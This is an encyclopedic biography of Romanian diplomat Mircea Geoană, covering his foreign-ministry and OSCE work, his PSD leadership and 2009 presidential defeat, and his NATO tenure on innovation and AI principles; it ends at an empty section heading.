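# Mircea Geoană: Romanian diplomat, politician and NATO Deputy Secretary General

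## Education, foreign service and four years as foreign minister, to 2004

Mircea Geoană, born in Bucharest on 14 July 1958, is a Romanian diplomat and politician. He was ambassador in Washington, foreign minister, leader of the Social Democratic Party (PSD), president of the Senate and twice a candidate for president of Romania. From 2019 to 2024 he was NATO's Deputy Secretary General, ranking second to the Secretary General. The NATO Parliamentary Assembly's *GEOANA Mircea*, a short official biography, records that he was the first person from a country that joined after the Cold War to hold the post. He chaired NATO's Innovation Board and spoke for the alliance on new technology, including artificial intelligence. His career spans Romania's move from the Warsaw Pact to NATO and the European Union. In most of his posts he prepared or argued for decisions that other people made, so it is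 often hard to tell how much he influenced the outcome.

### Romanian offices, NATO and the OSCE

Romania's 1991 constitution divides responsibility for foreign policy between the president and the government. The president, who is directly elected, represents the country abroad, concludes treaties in its name and appoints ambassadors on the government's proposal. The government negotiates the treaties. It is led by the prime minister, who needs the confidence of parliament and whose cabinet includes the foreign minister. Parliament has two chambers, the Chamber of Deputies and the Senate. The president of the Senate, an office Geoană later held, is first in line to act as head of state if the presidency falls vacant. Ion Iliescu was president until 1996 and again from 2000 to 2004, with Emil Constantinescu in between.

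NATO is a defence alliance of European and North American states, founded in 1949, whose members treat an attack on one as an attack on all. It decides by consensus, without a vote, so a single member can block a proposal, including an invitation to a new member. After an invitation, each member state ratifies the accession by its own procedure, which in the United States requires two thirds of the Senate. A candidate therefore needs the support of every member.

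The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) grew out of the East–West conference that produced the Helsinki Final Act of 1975. In 2001 it had 55 participating states, including Russia and the United States. It observes elections, trains police and keeps missions in conflict areas, but it has no troops and does not commit its members to defend one another. It too works by consensus. Bota and Chebeleu (2008), in *Romania and the OSCE*, trace that rule partly to communist Romania, which wanted to be free to take positions independent of the Soviet bloc. A different state chairs the organisation each year, and its foreign minister becomes Chairman-in-Office.

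### Training and the foreign ministry

Geoană studied mechanical engineering at the Polytechnic Institute in Bucharest and law at the University of Bucharest. According to *Mircea Geoană*, a biography from Aspen Institute Romania, the policy forum he founded, he graduated in 1992 from the École nationale d'administration in Paris, the school for France's senior civil servants, and in 1999 from a World Bank executive programme at Harvard Business School. In 2005 he received a doctorate in economics, which critics have since disputed.

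Geoană joined the foreign ministry in 1990, a few months after the fall of Nicolae Ceaușescu's regime. Because he spoke French, he started on relations with France. He rose fast, according to the curriculum vitae in European Forum Alpbach's *Mircea GEOANA Minister of Foreign Affairs, Romania*. He became director of European affairs, a department that covered NATO, the European Community and the Council of Europe, and in 1991 he was Romania's chief delegate when senior officials met at the conference that later became the OSCE. NATO's biography dates the directorship from 1991, so it must have overlapped with the Paris course. He was the ministry's spokesman from 1993 to 1995. In 1994 he became director general for Asia, Latin America, the Middle East and Africa, and a year later he took on Europe and North America as well.

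Geoană went from his first post in the foreign ministry to the embassy in Washington in six years. The timing presumably helped, because the ministry was turning toward the West and could use young officials who spoke foreign languages and had little history in the service.

### Washington, 1996 to 2000

Geoană took over the embassy in February 1996, aged 37, and was the youngest ambassador in the Romanian corps, according to his institute. His main task was to help Romania join NATO. *Romania's bid to join NATO in the first wave of enlargement* (Toader, 2020) draws on declassified American documents to describe Washington's objections. Officials there objected to Iliescu's coalition with three extremist parties and the slow pace of reform, and they wanted better treatment of the Hungarian minority. One of Toader's notes cites a meeting on 1 February 1996 between Strobe Talbott, the deputy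 secretary of state in charge of NATO policy, and the unnamed "new Romanian ambassador", who, given the date, was almost certainly Geoană. That October, Talbott told Romania's foreign minister that the United States could not commit itself to Romania for the first round.

A month later Constantinescu's centre-right alliance won the elections. Geoană stayed in his post, now representing the opponents of the president who had sent him. The new government's first priority was an invitation to join NATO at the Madrid summit of July 1997, and it quickly changed the mood. Just before the summit, the American ambassador in Bucharest cabled home that Romania, which had been on nobody's "NATO radar screen" a year earlier, was now at the centre of the storm.

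The lobbying was not enough, because the American objections only partly concerned Romania itself. President Clinton told his French counterpart, Jacques Chirac, in May 1997 that Romania lacked a sufficient track record. But Washington also wanted later rounds of enlargement, above all for the Baltic states, which had reformed faster than Romania but which it would not yet admit because of Russia. Ronald Asmus, who worked on enlargement at the State Department, thought that taking Romania and leaving out Estonia would have made a mockery of the claims that performance counted and that Moscow had no veto. Toader shows that there was also a tactical reason to leave Romania and Slovenia out for the time being, since their European sponsors would then have a stake in supporting further enlargement.

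Chirac disagreed. He replied that everyone knew there would be more rounds, and that the new government deserved a reward for its reforms and for settling old quarrels with its neighbours. French officials also feared that admitting Hungary without Romania would cause a "psychological trauma" in Romania and help the nationalists. American officials countered that a country that threatened to fall apart if left out had given a reason for not inviting it.

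Other Romanian leaders joined the ambassador's campaign in Washington for NATO membership. Foreign Minister Adrian Severin came in April. The speaker of the Senate, Petre Roman, set off on 9 June hoping to win over as many senators as he could, according to RFE/RL's *Romania* (1997). On 12 June the Clinton administration announced that it would support only Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic, although most European members also wanted Romania and Slovenia (RFE/RL 1997). Prime Minister Victor Ciorbea still flew over, but conceded to reporters before he left that changing Clinton's mind might be impossible (RFE/RL 1997). NATO invited the three countries at its summit on 8–9 July, after "some hard bargaining", according to *NATO*, a briefing for the US Congress (Sloan 1997).

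In principle, the consensus rule also gave France a veto. Chirac could have refused to agree to inviting three countries, but then NATO would have invited nobody, and Romania would have been no nearer to membership.

None of this is strong evidence for or against Geoană's performance as ambassador, because the objections were to the length of Romania's reform record and the order in which candidates would be admitted, which an embassy could not change. There is little evidence of what he personally contributed, since the surviving documents mostly record talks between presidents and ministers. He did gain a lasting familiarity with Washington. When he returned in 2001 to testify before a congressional commission, he said it was "like coming home".

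Geoană credits Paris with helping Romania. Agerpres' *Geoană*, a dispatch of 3 December 2026 from the national news agency, quotes him calling Chirac Romania's "most passionate and most credible advocate and friend" during its efforts to join NATO and the EU. The American documents show that Chirac argued passionately for Romania in 1997, but he lost that argument. The friendship was also strained at times. In February 2003, when Geoană was foreign minister, Chirac publicly scolded Romania and other candidates for siding with Washington over Iraq.

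### Foreign minister, 2000 to 2004

The Social Democrats returned to power at the end of 2000, with Iliescu as president again and Adrian Năstase as prime minister. Geoană, then 42, became foreign minister on 28 December and also took charge of the OSCE four days later.

The OSCE's Istanbul summit had chosen Romania for that post in November 1999, under the previous government and despite the doubts of several members of the US Congress. It was a difficult post to inherit. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *OSCE's New Chairmanship to Support Endangered Countries*, the OSCE's ministerial meeting in Vienna in late 2000 had collapsed because Russia opposed a nearly unanimous position on Chechnya, Moldova, Georgia and Belarus.

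At a security conference in Munich in February 2001, Geoană, then OSCE chairman, spoke against any Russian sphere of influence and said of Belarus's president, Alyaksandr Lukashenka, that Europe had "one more dictator to go", according to the Jamestown Foundation's *We Have Nothing to Sphere* (2001). Lukashenka was still in power more than twenty years after Geoană's chairmanship ended. In his first address to the OSCE's Permanent Council, on 11 January, Geoană had named a mission in Belgrade as his first priority, RFE/RL (2001) reported, and he opened one during the year.

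The hardest problem was Macedonia (now North Macedonia), where ethnic Albanian rebels and the government came close to civil war. The two sides signed a framework agreement on 13 August 2001. Geoană travelled to Skopje repeatedly, often with NATO's Secretary General, George Robertson, or the EU's foreign policy chief, Javier Solana. NATO disarmed the rebels, an American envoy took part in the diplomacy, and the OSCE supplied monitors and prepared to take over police training. The OSCE also ran Kosovo's elections in November 2001.

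In *Die OSZE unter dem Amtierenden Vorsitz Rumäniens*, his review of Romania's year as OSCE chair, Geoană counts the return of an OSCE group to Chechnya among the year's greatest successes. He opened the group's office there on 15 June. He also writes that measures by the Russian authorities made the return possible. A chairman's power is limited because any one state can block a decision. The OSCE was still pressing for a political settlement in Moldova and the withdrawal of foreign troops when he handed the chairmanship to Portugal.

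According to the same review, the OSCE's missions in Estonia and Latvia could continue only if the members agreed by consensus to a new mandate. The Romanian chair could not force a decision on the members, but it could let the missions close by not proposing a renewal. It did so after the heads of both missions reported in December that their work was done.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the OSCE turned its attention to terrorism. Geoană set out possible contributions at a special meeting on 21 September, and ministers adopted a plan of action in Bucharest on 4 December. US Secretary of State Colin Powell thanked him there for "outstanding leadership" (*Powell Remarks following the OSCE Ministerial Council*, 2001), though some praise would be expected from a guest at a closing meeting. Ambassador Liviu Bota did much of the daily work in Vienna, where he chaired 60 meetings of the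 Permanent Council and 150 informal ones. Bota told the OSCE that he found Geoană "young, dynamic and brilliant", and also that the chairmanship belongs to a whole country and "not just to an individual or two".

Christopher Smith, a Republican congressman who had been among the doubters of 1999, is a more useful witness. At a hearing published by the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe as *Romania's Chairmanship of the OSCE* (2002), he said that Romania had earned high marks abroad but listed problems at home. Statues of Ion Antonescu, the wartime dictator executed as a war criminal, still stood on public land, the criminal defamation law was still in force, and the mayor of Piatra Neamț had just proposed a walled, guarded ghetto for Roma, a plan that Năstase had condemned. In his opening testimony, Geoană replied mildly, thanking the commission for drawing attention to "some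 legacies of the past". His review of the year presents Romania's handling of national minorities as a model for others. That is hard to reconcile with Smith's list, although the chairmanship did hold a conference in Bucharest on Roma and Sinti that led to an OSCE action plan two years later.

On 7 December 2001 the EU's justice and interior ministers decided to drop the visa requirement from 1 January 2002 for Romanians travelling to the Schengen area, the group of European countries without border checks between them. The condition was tighter control of illegal emigration. Romanians probably noticed this change more than anything done at the OSCE. As foreign minister, Geoană could argue for it in European capitals, but the border police and the interior ministry had to do much of what the EU wanted.

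NATO invited Romania to join in November 2002, and it became a member in March 2004. Bota and Chebeleu, who both worked on the OSCE chairmanship, have "no doubt" that it helped, but they offer no evidence from the governments that made the decision. Other causes seem more important. Clinton had found Romania's track record too short in 1997, and by 2002 it was five years longer. Romania's government and parliament had backed the United States after September 2001. The second round of enlargement that American officials had promised in 1997 had also come, and it now included the Baltic states. *Landmarks of Euro-Atlantic Integration*, a study of Romanian security policy, emphasizes agreement among the country's leaders and the outside pull of NATO and the EU. On that reading, Geoană carried out, with energy and good American contacts, a policy that Constantinescu's government had already pursued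 and that Iliescu and Năstase shared.

Geoană's personal influence is clearest in the treaty with Russia. Talks began in October 2001, during his OSCE year, and ended with the signing in Moscow on 4 July 2003. The treaty left each country free to join any alliance, which was useful to Romania as it prepared to enter NATO. Geoană and the Russian foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, addressed the two countries' quarrels over history in a separate statement in their own names, so that these could not hold up the treaty.

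Romania held the presidency of the UN Security Council in July 2004 because it had an elected seat that year and the presidency rotates monthly among members in alphabetical order. On 29 January 2001 Geoană had been the first OSCE chairman to address the Council at a meeting on co-operation between the UN and the OSCE. Bota and Chebeleu present a resolution of October 2005 on the UN's work with regional bodies as the sequel to that meeting. The resolution was a Romanian initiative, but Geoană had left office by then.

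Geoană had a smaller role in the EU negotiations than might be expected of a foreign minister. They had opened in 2000, before he took office, and a separate ministry for European integration handled them, with Vasile Pușcaș as chief negotiator. Năstase's government as a whole had to pass the laws that the EU required. Member states still had misgivings about the economy and corruption at the end, but on 16–17 December 2004 their leaders approved Romania's admission, with the treaty to be signed in 2005 and entry set for 2007.

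By then the government was about to leave office. Geoană had run for mayor of Bucharest in June, while still foreign minister, and lost to Traian Băsescu, who then beat Năstase in the presidential election in December. Geoană left the ministry on 28 December 2004, exactly four years after he took office.

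## Party leader and presidential candidate, 2004 to 2018

Geoană's first election was the June 2004 race for mayor of Bucharest, which he lost heavily. He had joined the PSD only in 2001, because career diplomats could not belong to a party. He came second with 225,774 votes, or 29.74%. Băsescu, the incumbent, won nearly 55% in the first round, avoiding a runoff, according to a 2005 American embassy cable published by Scoop. *Romania Election Update* (2009), a profile of Geoană by the US Embassy in Bucharest, blames the candidacy on Năstase, who it says was jealous of a rising rival. It adds that Geoană's attempt to pass as a blue-collar populist, which included wearing rubber boots, still amused people five years later.

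The PSD had planned to make Geoană prime minister if Năstase won the presidency that December. Năstase lost, and Geoană entered parliament as an opposition senator for Dolj, a county in the south-west. Iliescu held Geoană partly responsible for the defeat. He thought Geoană had lost votes by talking, between the two rounds, of a coalition with the UDMR, the Hungarian minority's party. In March 2005 Iliescu publicly called Geoană a *prostănac*, roughly a fool.

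### Beating the party's founder

A month later Geoană ran against Iliescu for the leadership, announcing his candidacy on 19 April, two days before the congress. American diplomats expected him to lose. US Embassy Bucharest's *Former Romanian Ruling Party Prepares for National Congress; Few Prospects for Reform* (2005) reported that Iliescu and Năstase had put their feud aside and agreed to share the two top posts. The powerful county leaders, whom Romanians call "barons", had a large say in choosing the 1,500 or so delegates. But polls showed that Geoană was the most popular politician in the party, and the delegates would vote in secret for the first time. Europa Liberă Moldova reported that he won by 964 votes to 530 and said the party could now regain its credibility.

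The Romanian press attributed the upset to a last-minute deal among leaders who opposed Iliescu, and to Iliescu's mistakes, such as addressing the delegates as "comrades". According to the embassy's later profile, the old guard, including Năstase, decided that a fresh face would rid the party of its reputation for corruption while they kept the real power. On either account, Geoană owed his victory to people who did not share his programme. The vote also suggests this, because only about a quarter of the county organisations had backed the reformers before the congress, yet Geoană won almost two thirds of the votes.

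Geoană offered to modernise the party. He called himself a "Third Way" social democrat and quoted Anthony Giddens, the sociologist who advised Tony Blair, but this meant little to the party's mostly rural branches. His main initiative was a petition drive called the Revolution of the Good, which sought a single-chamber parliament and a new electoral system. The drive failed, and four years later Băsescu used the single-chamber proposal against him.

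When anti-corruption prosecutors opened an investigation of Năstase, Geoană made him give up his party post and the speakership of the Chamber of Deputies. Năstase then joined Iliescu in opposing him. Geoană was re-elected at an extraordinary congress in December 2006 with 977 votes to 385 for Sorin Oprescu, according to HotNews' *Mircea Geoana re-elected head of Social Democrats*. The embassy believed he kept his position by handing power to the barons and dropping reform. In 2007 the party failed to remove Băsescu from office or bring down the government, and it did poorly in the European elections. Romania entered the European Union during Geoană's term, though the PSD was in opposition at the time. A later PSD leader, Sorin Grindeanu, spoke favourably of Geoană's term at a party congress in November 2025, noting that Romania had joined the Union during it, according to Romania Insider's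 *Romanian Social Democrats elect new leadership*.

In December 2008 Geoană took the PSD into a coalition with Băsescu's Democratic Liberal Party (PD-L). Iliescu and Năstase objected fiercely, but the party was short of money and the barons wanted back in government. Geoană became president of the Senate on 19 December.

### The programme and the first round

The coalition lasted nine months. *Romania Presidential Election 22 November and 6 December 2009* (2010), the final report of the OSCE/ODIHR election observers, describes its collapse. Prime Minister Emil Boc dismissed the PSD interior minister, who had alleged that the PD-L was preparing to manipulate the election, and the other PSD ministers resigned on 1 October. Parliament voted out the remaining government on 13 October. The PSD, the National Liberals and the UDMR agreed on Klaus Iohannis, the mayor of Sibiu, as prime minister,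 but Băsescu refused to nominate him, and Romania voted under a caretaker cabinet.

This gave Geoană his best argument, that only he had a majority in parliament and could end the deadlock. He called his programme "One Romania" and promised reconciliation after five years of conflict under Băsescu. He also promised higher pensions and large investments in farming and infrastructure, without explaining where the money would come from. *Cezarul a învins!* ("Caesar has won!", 2010), a post-mortem by Institutul „Ovidiu Şincai”, a left-wing think tank hostile to Băsescu, concedes that this looked like demagogy. The embassy called the platform a "hodgepodge of grandiose promises" and noted that it hardly mentioned reform.

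Băsescu called a referendum on a single-chamber parliament with at most 300 members, set it for the day of the first round, and built his campaign around it. Geoană stayed away from a debate in Cluj on 14 November, which many commentators saw as a sign of weakness.

| | First round | Runoff, first count | Runoff, final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Băsescu | 3,153,640 (32.45%) | 5,275,808 (50.33%) | 5,277,068 (50.34%) |
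| Geoană | 3,027,838 (31.15%) | 5,205,760 (49.67%) | 5,206,747 (49.66%) |
| Băsescu's lead | 125,802 | 70,048 | 70,321 |

Geoană drew the PSD's usual electorate, despite his years in Washington and Paris. An exit poll cited by the institute gave him 41.6% of first-round voters over sixty, but only 23.2% of those under thirty and 22.8% of graduates.

### The visit to Moscow

On 10 November, twelve days before the first round, Romanian media reported that Geoană had made a private visit to Moscow on 27 April and met the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev. After initial denials of any knowledge of the meeting, the visit was confirmed by Geoană's campaign team and Cristian Diaconescu, a Social Democrat who had been foreign minister at the time. Băsescu objected that Geoană had not informed him as head of the Supreme Council of National Defence. Crin Antonescu, the Liberal candidate, also criticised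 the visit and the way Geoană had organised it. According to press reports, the alleged organiser was Boris Golovin, a Russian businessman with interests in Romanian energy who presented himself as a former military intelligence officer. Băsescu's side began portraying Geoană as Moscow's man.

US Embassy Bucharest's *Romania Presidential Elections* (2009), a cable of 30 November, reports that Geoană made two secret trips to Moscow that year. He made one of them on a plane belonging to Sorin Ovidiu Vântu, a wealthy media owner. The American diplomats thought the disclosures had not hurt him much.

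Geoană said publicly that Băsescu took too hard a line with Russia, and that disputes in some areas should not prevent a civil dialogue in others. The embassy recalled that as foreign minister he had backed NATO membership for the Baltic states and pressed Moscow to withdraw its troops from Georgia and Moldova. It expected no major change in foreign policy if he won, except that he would probably prefer South Stream, a Russian-sponsored gas pipeline in which some of his rich backers had interests, to the rival Nabucco project that Băsescu supported. His record does not fit the label "Moscow's man", but it was reasonable to ask why the holder of the second-highest office in the state had kept such a trip quiet, and the early denials can only have made it look worse.

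### The Liberal alliance and the last week

Antonescu had come third with 20.02%. On 25 November he and Geoană signed an agreement to support each other in the runoff and to make Iohannis prime minister if Geoană won. The UDMR and the deputies of the smaller national minorities joined them. Geoană, Antonescu and the UDMR's candidate had won a combined 55% of the first-round vote. A poll that the institute cites put Geoană eight points ahead as the last week began. The embassy also thought he would probably win, but warned on 30 November that a blunder by Geoană and a late surge by Băsescu "could turn the tides quickly".

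Three episodes followed that may have lost Geoană votes. The first began on 26 November, when a newspaper published a video clip that appeared to show Băsescu hitting a boy at a rally in 2004. Băsescu said the footage had been manipulated, though according to the institute he admitted after the election that he had pushed the boy. Realitatea TV, which Vântu owned, and the Antena channels, linked to Geoană's ally Dan Voiculescu, showed the clip repeatedly. These stations were already hostile to Băsescu. OSCE/ODIHR monitors found that 72% of Antena 1's prime-time news coverage of him before the first round was negative. The institute believes the repetition made Băsescu look like a victim and supported his claim that "moguls" controlled his opponent.

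On 1 December Geoană went to Timișoara, where the 1989 revolution began, to sign a local pact with Antonescu, Iohannis and the city's mayor. A few weeks before the revolution's twentieth anniversary, the organisers hung a campaign banner from the balcony of the opera house, a symbol of the uprising. Protesters disrupted the meeting, and anti-communist demonstrations spread to Bucharest and other cities. The institute suspects the PD-L of organising them, but it also faults Geoană's staff for choosing the location.

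The third episode came with the only debate between the two men, held in the Palace of the Parliament on 3 December and lasting three hours. Geoană spoke about reorganising the state, agriculture and jobs, and defended the Liberal alliance as sincere. Băsescu promised faster reform of the state and warned that Iliescu and former communist officials would return to power with Geoană. The night before, Geoană had visited Vântu at home. Many Romanians blamed Vântu for the collapse of the FNI, an investment fund in which some 315,000 people had lost money. A key figure in the case had just been arrested in Indonesia. Geoană had publicly called Vântu "malefic" that morning. Vântu said Geoană was a friend who had come to relax. Geoană swore on a Bible that he had promised no favours to Vântu, Voiculescu or Dinu Patriciu, another rich businessman. The institute, which puts the audience at 4.9 million,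 found that he never convincingly explained the friendship.

### The count and the court

Exit polls on 6 December gave Geoană more than 51%, according to Business Review, and he made an acceptance speech that evening, but Băsescu was ahead by morning.

Votes from abroad gave Băsescu his victory. Romanians living abroad cast 146,876 valid votes, over 50,000 more than in the first round, and according to the institute, Băsescu won 78% of them. His lead of about 82,000 votes abroad was larger than his overall lead, so Geoană must have won inside Romania by roughly 12,000 votes. The votes from abroad do not fully explain the error in the exit polls, which overestimated Geoană's share by about a point even if they covered only voters in Romania.

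On 8 December the PSD and its small ally, Voiculescu's Conservative Party, asked the Constitutional Court to annul the runoff, claiming that 263,170 votes were fraudulent. They pointed to the number of invalid ballots, false identity numbers on voter lists, corrected tally sheets, and heavy voting abroad and at the special polling stations for people away from home. On 11 December the court ordered a recount of all 138,476 invalid ballots. Even if all of them had proved valid, Geoană would have needed three quarters of them to win. DW's *Disputed poll* quoted a Romanian commentator who doubted that the recount could change the result. The recount yielded 1,260 more votes for Băsescu and 987 more for Geoană.

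JURIST's *Romania court declares incumbent winner of disputed presidential election* (2009) reported that the judges unanimously rejected the complaint on 14 December. They held that the PSD had not proved its claim about the special polling stations, where extra booths and stamps explained the high numbers. They also held that a lopsided result abroad reflected voters' choice and was not in itself fraud, and that the statements alleging fraud did not show which authority, if any, had received them.

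OSCE/ODIHR observers reported credible cases of vote buying in four cities, and the police identified 279 people suspected of voting more than once in the runoff. Nearly a million people had voted away from their home polling station, and staff had no reliable way to check whether they had already voted elsewhere. Finding out would have required comparing all the voter lists, which would have taken months, but the law gave a losing candidate three days to file. The court could therefore rule only that the PSD had not proved fraud on the scale it alleged. The known cases involved far fewer than 70,000 votes, and the observers judged the election generally in line with international standards.

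### Explanations of the defeat

The think tank judged that the safeguards had been better than in earlier elections, although it had good reason to support the charge of fraud. It blamed the defeat on the losing side's mistakes, above all the visit to Vântu. It estimated that the visit lost them 400,000 votes and was the only mistake big enough to change the result.

The first part of this is more convincing than the second. The estimate rests on an assumption about how the fund's victims and their families voted, not on a survey. The margin was 70,321 votes, so Geoană would have become president if 35,161 of Băsescu's voters had switched to him. The scene in Timișoara might have lost him that many votes, and so might the lack of any real campaign among Romanians abroad, many of whom blamed the PSD for the corruption that had made them leave. Many Hungarian voters also ignored the UDMR's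 advice and chose Băsescu. Geoană's eight-point lead may have been partly an illusion, since the exit polls also overstated his support. The institute published its verdict on 17 January 2010, five weeks before a party congress that would decide his future.

### Two expulsions and a party of his own

At the congress on 20 February, Victor Ponta beat Geoană for the party leadership by 856 votes to 781. Iliescu and Năstase backed Ponta (Mediafax, *Romanian Social Democrats Elect Victor Ponta For Party President*, 2010). So did two candidates who dropped out on the day, the Constanța party baron Radu Mazăre and the veteran organiser Miron Mitrea. Diaconescu withdrew in Geoană's favour. Even after losing the presidential election in December, Geoană had the support of nearly half the delegates.

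He remained president of the Senate and criticised the new leaders. In December 2010 the party suspended him for six months over statements it considered harmful to its unity. The following autumn he attacked Iliescu, announced that he wanted to run for president again, and met officials in the United States without telling the party. The PSD's senators asked him to give up the Senate presidency, and he refused. On 22 November 2011 the party's executive expelled him by 50 votes to 5, with 3 abstentions, for breaking its statutes. The next day the Senate removed him as its president by 112 votes to 2.

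He made peace with the party in the autumn of 2012. That December he won his Senate seat again with 70.75% of the vote, as a candidate of the PSD's alliance with the Liberals. In February 2014 Ponta, by then prime minister, made him his high representative for strategic economic projects. Ponta then ran for president and lost to Iohannis, whom Geoană had wanted as prime minister five years earlier. On 27 November 2014 the PSD expelled Geoană for good, together with Marian Vanghelie and Dan Șova, who had also criticised the leadership. Geoană also lost his government post.

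The party cited its rules to justify the first expulsion. Geoană said the final break came because Ponta had abandoned the PSD's centre-left identity. But Geoană had taken the party into government with the centre-right in 2008, and he had worked for Ponta until the month of the final expulsion. Rivalry over the leadership and the presidency better explains both breaks. The local bosses he had strengthened were loyal as long as he could offer them a share of power, and after 2009 he had little to offer.

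In March 2015 he founded the Romanian Social Party, which supported a motion of no confidence in Ponta's government that June. The party won no more than 1.2% in the 2016 local elections, and Geoană left the Senate that December. One account dates the party's dissolution to 2017, while others have Geoană leading it until 2018. By then he held no elected office, though he was still president of Aspen Institute Romania.

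## NATO Deputy Secretary General: innovation and artificial intelligence, 2019 to 2024

On 17 July 2019, NATO Secretary General Jens Stoltenberg announced that Geoană, who had been out of parliament for two and a half years, would be his next deputy. Geoană succeeded Rose Gottemoeller, an American arms control expert, on 17 October. AFP's *NATO names first deputy chief from former eastern bloc* (2019) called the choice "something of a landmark" because Romania had once faced NATO across the Iron Curtain, but added that the deputy has less influence than the Secretary General. Romania's foreign ministry, quoted in Necula's *MAE* (2019), described the post as the highest Romania had held in the alliance. Romania had been a member for fifteen years, and Moscow still objected to NATO's growing influence in the region. According to Emerging Europe, Geoană called the appointment "a recognition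 of Romania's strong contribution to NATO".

### What the deputy could do

The deputy assists the Secretary General, stands in for him when he is away, and chairs several senior committees and working groups. Member governments make decisions by consensus, so even the Secretary General can only propose subjects for discussion, mediate and steer them toward agreement, according to NATO's description of the two posts.

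Stoltenberg asked Geoană to be the "champion of innovation". Geoană chaired the Innovation Board, which brings together senior officials from NATO's civilian and military bodies to coordinate their work on new technology. In September 2020 an advisory group of 12 experts from companies and universities presented its recommendations to the board. In its first annual report, published in March 2021, the group called for a network of innovation centres and new ways to finance innovation together with private investors. That June, NATO's leaders agreed to set up DIANA, an accelerator for start-ups, and the NATO Innovation Fund.

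NATO's *Innovation and technology*, an overview updated on 30 November 2026, traces the DIANA accelerator and the NATO Innovation Fund to NATO 2030, a reform agenda that Stoltenberg launched in 2020. Geoană said that a colleague called James, presumably James Appathurai, who later ran DIANA, had worked on the idea for the accelerator for some time. Foreign ministers endorsed DIANA's charter in April 2022, and each ally decided for itself whether to put money into the fund. Geoană's own contribution is most visible in his advocacy. He urged officials to offer test centres and insisted that allies with few venture capitalists and less well-endowed universities should benefit too.

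### DIANA, from the call to the military user

DIANA first calls for proposals on specific military problems, such as communicating under jamming or supplying energy. It looks for "dual-use" technology, which has both civilian and military customers. Each selected company receives €100,000 for a six-month first phase, according to *Innovators hope Nato's Diana scheme will open doors*, a report by the news service Science Business. The companies work with mentors at an accelerator site, try out their products at test centres and meet military users.

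A few then enter a second phase, called Mission Track, and receive another €300,000. DIANA takes no shares in return. Through its Rapid Adoption Service, armed forces can test a product in operational settings before they buy it in quantity, as NATO (2026) explains. Each ally or NATO body still decides whether to buy.

The programme has grown quickly. DIANA chose 44 companies from over 1,300 applicants in 2023, 73 for 2025 and 150 for 2026. The 2026 companies came from 24 countries and were chosen from more than 3,600 proposals. NATO DIANA (2026) announced in September that 15 of them, about one in 240 of the original proposals, had reached Mission Track. When it announced the 2026 cohort, NATO DIANA (2025) described its network as expanding, with 16 accelerator sites and more than 200 test centres. The number of test centres has risen from 182, but NATO had announced 23 accelerator sites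 in March 2024.

DIANA is small by the standards of defence spending. A report from the technology site Sifted, republished by BeBeez in June 2025, put its annual budget at about €50 million. By comparison, the allies announced more than $40 billion over five years for defences against drones at their Ankara summit in July 2026. DIANA has also lacked stable leadership. Its managing director, Deeph Chana, left in June 2025 and Appathurai took over as interim head in July, according to *NATO tech accelerator hires new interim managing director amid shakeup* (Sraders, 2025). In September 2026 DIANA still had an acting director, Jyoti Hirani-Driver.

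DSEI, a defence trade fair, suggests judging DIANA by the contracts its companies win and the number of early technologies that reach maturity. DIANA's announcements give totals of applicants, grants and test centres, which measure neither. Its work with Ukraine may provide a better test. The two signed a memorandum on developing and testing technology together on 29 October 2026. In autumn 2022, Geoană had told NATO's first conference on data and AI that the alliance should learn from Ukraine's use of new technology in the war.

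### The NATO Innovation Fund

Unlike DIANA, the fund is a venture capital investor, buying shares in young companies and aiming to sell them at a profit. Participating allies supply the money and professional investors manage it. The fund also invests in other venture funds, partly to reach countries where start-ups struggle to find capital. In a November 2022 speech in Bucharest, published by NATO, Geoană said the fund should show private investors promising areas rather than compete with them.

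Seventeen allies signed up to design the fund in October 2021, and 22 had committed to it by the Madrid summit of June 2022. Finland and Sweden followed when they joined NATO. Canada became the 25th participant on 21 November 2026, and the first from North America, according to the Department of National Defence's *Canada to Join the NATO Innovation Fund* (2026). The United States, which has by far the alliance's largest venture capital market, has therefore not joined. Dina (2026) reports in *Canada joins the NATO Innovation Fund, its 25th ally, with €64.6m* that Canada had said since 2023 that it would join, and that its contribution brings total commitments to more than €1.1 billion.

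The fund has been cautious or slow to invest. Tech.eu's investment tracker, *NATO Innovation Fund*, lists ten companies that the fund backed in eleven financing rounds between 2024 and 2026. Those rounds raised €258 million, including money from other investors. Three of the fund's five original partners had left by mid-2025.

Companies in the portfolio still need customers, so the fund's staff introduce them to allied governments, with some success. In July 2026 the NATO Innovation Fund (2026) reported that Luxembourg's defence directorate had signed a multi-year agreement with Uplift360, an advanced materials company the fund had backed. But when Canada joined, the fund's president, Ari Jónsson, called faster adoption "the next step", which suggests that contracts are still hard to win.

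In his remarks to the 2022 conference on data and AI, also published by NATO, Geoană described how the two programmes would fit together. A start-up would test its technology with DIANA, get some money from the fund and finally use NATO's approval to attract private capital. He then asked the officials and executives in the room for help with procurement. Four years later, both programmes discuss procurement more than any other topic.

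### The six principles

NATO's defence ministers endorsed its first AI strategy in October 2021. At its centre are six Principles of Responsible Use, which cover every type of AI application throughout its life. The summary published by NATO commits the alliance and its members to the following:

- Lawfulness: they will develop and use AI in accordance with national and international law, including humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) and human rights law where these apply.
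- Responsibility and accountability: they will use "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and humans will remain clearly responsible.
- Explainability and traceability: AI applications will be "appropriately understandable and transparent", and NATO or national authorities will have ways to verify and validate them.
- Reliability: each application will have explicit, well-defined uses, and tests of its safety, security and robustness in those uses will continue for as long as it is in service.
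- Governability: applications will work as intended and allow "appropriate human-machine interaction". People will be able to detect unintended consequences and to step in, for instance by switching off a system that misbehaves.
- Bias mitigation: developers and users will take active steps to minimise unintended bias in applications and data sets.

The strategy calls the principles a baseline. They leave existing national and international obligations unchanged, and some allies already had principles of their own. The first principle therefore restates duties states already have. The others add political commitments, but the word "appropriate" leaves much of their content open to interpretation. A government that lets a system choose targets with little supervision and one that requires an officer to approve every strike could both call their human-machine interaction appropriate. The summary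 does not prohibit any class of weapon or provide a penalty for a breach.

It does promise practical work, including risk or impact assessments before NATO deploys AI, and test centres that develop good practice. In October 2022 defence ministers approved the Data and AI Review Board to put the principles into practice. Its members come from governments, universities, companies and civil society. The board first met in February 2023 and began work on a certification standard for responsible AI, meant to be easy to use. A common certificate could spare each ally from repeating the same checks on a product. NATO's overview, which lists milestones up to July 2026, mentions the start of this work but no finished standard.

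In July 2024, shortly before Geoană resigned to run for president of Romania, NATO's leaders endorsed a revised AI strategy. The revision responded to advances such as generative AI and kept the six principles. NATO summarizes the aims of the two strategies as faster adoption, responsible use, support for new AI capabilities and protection against hostile uses.

### Geoană's case for AI

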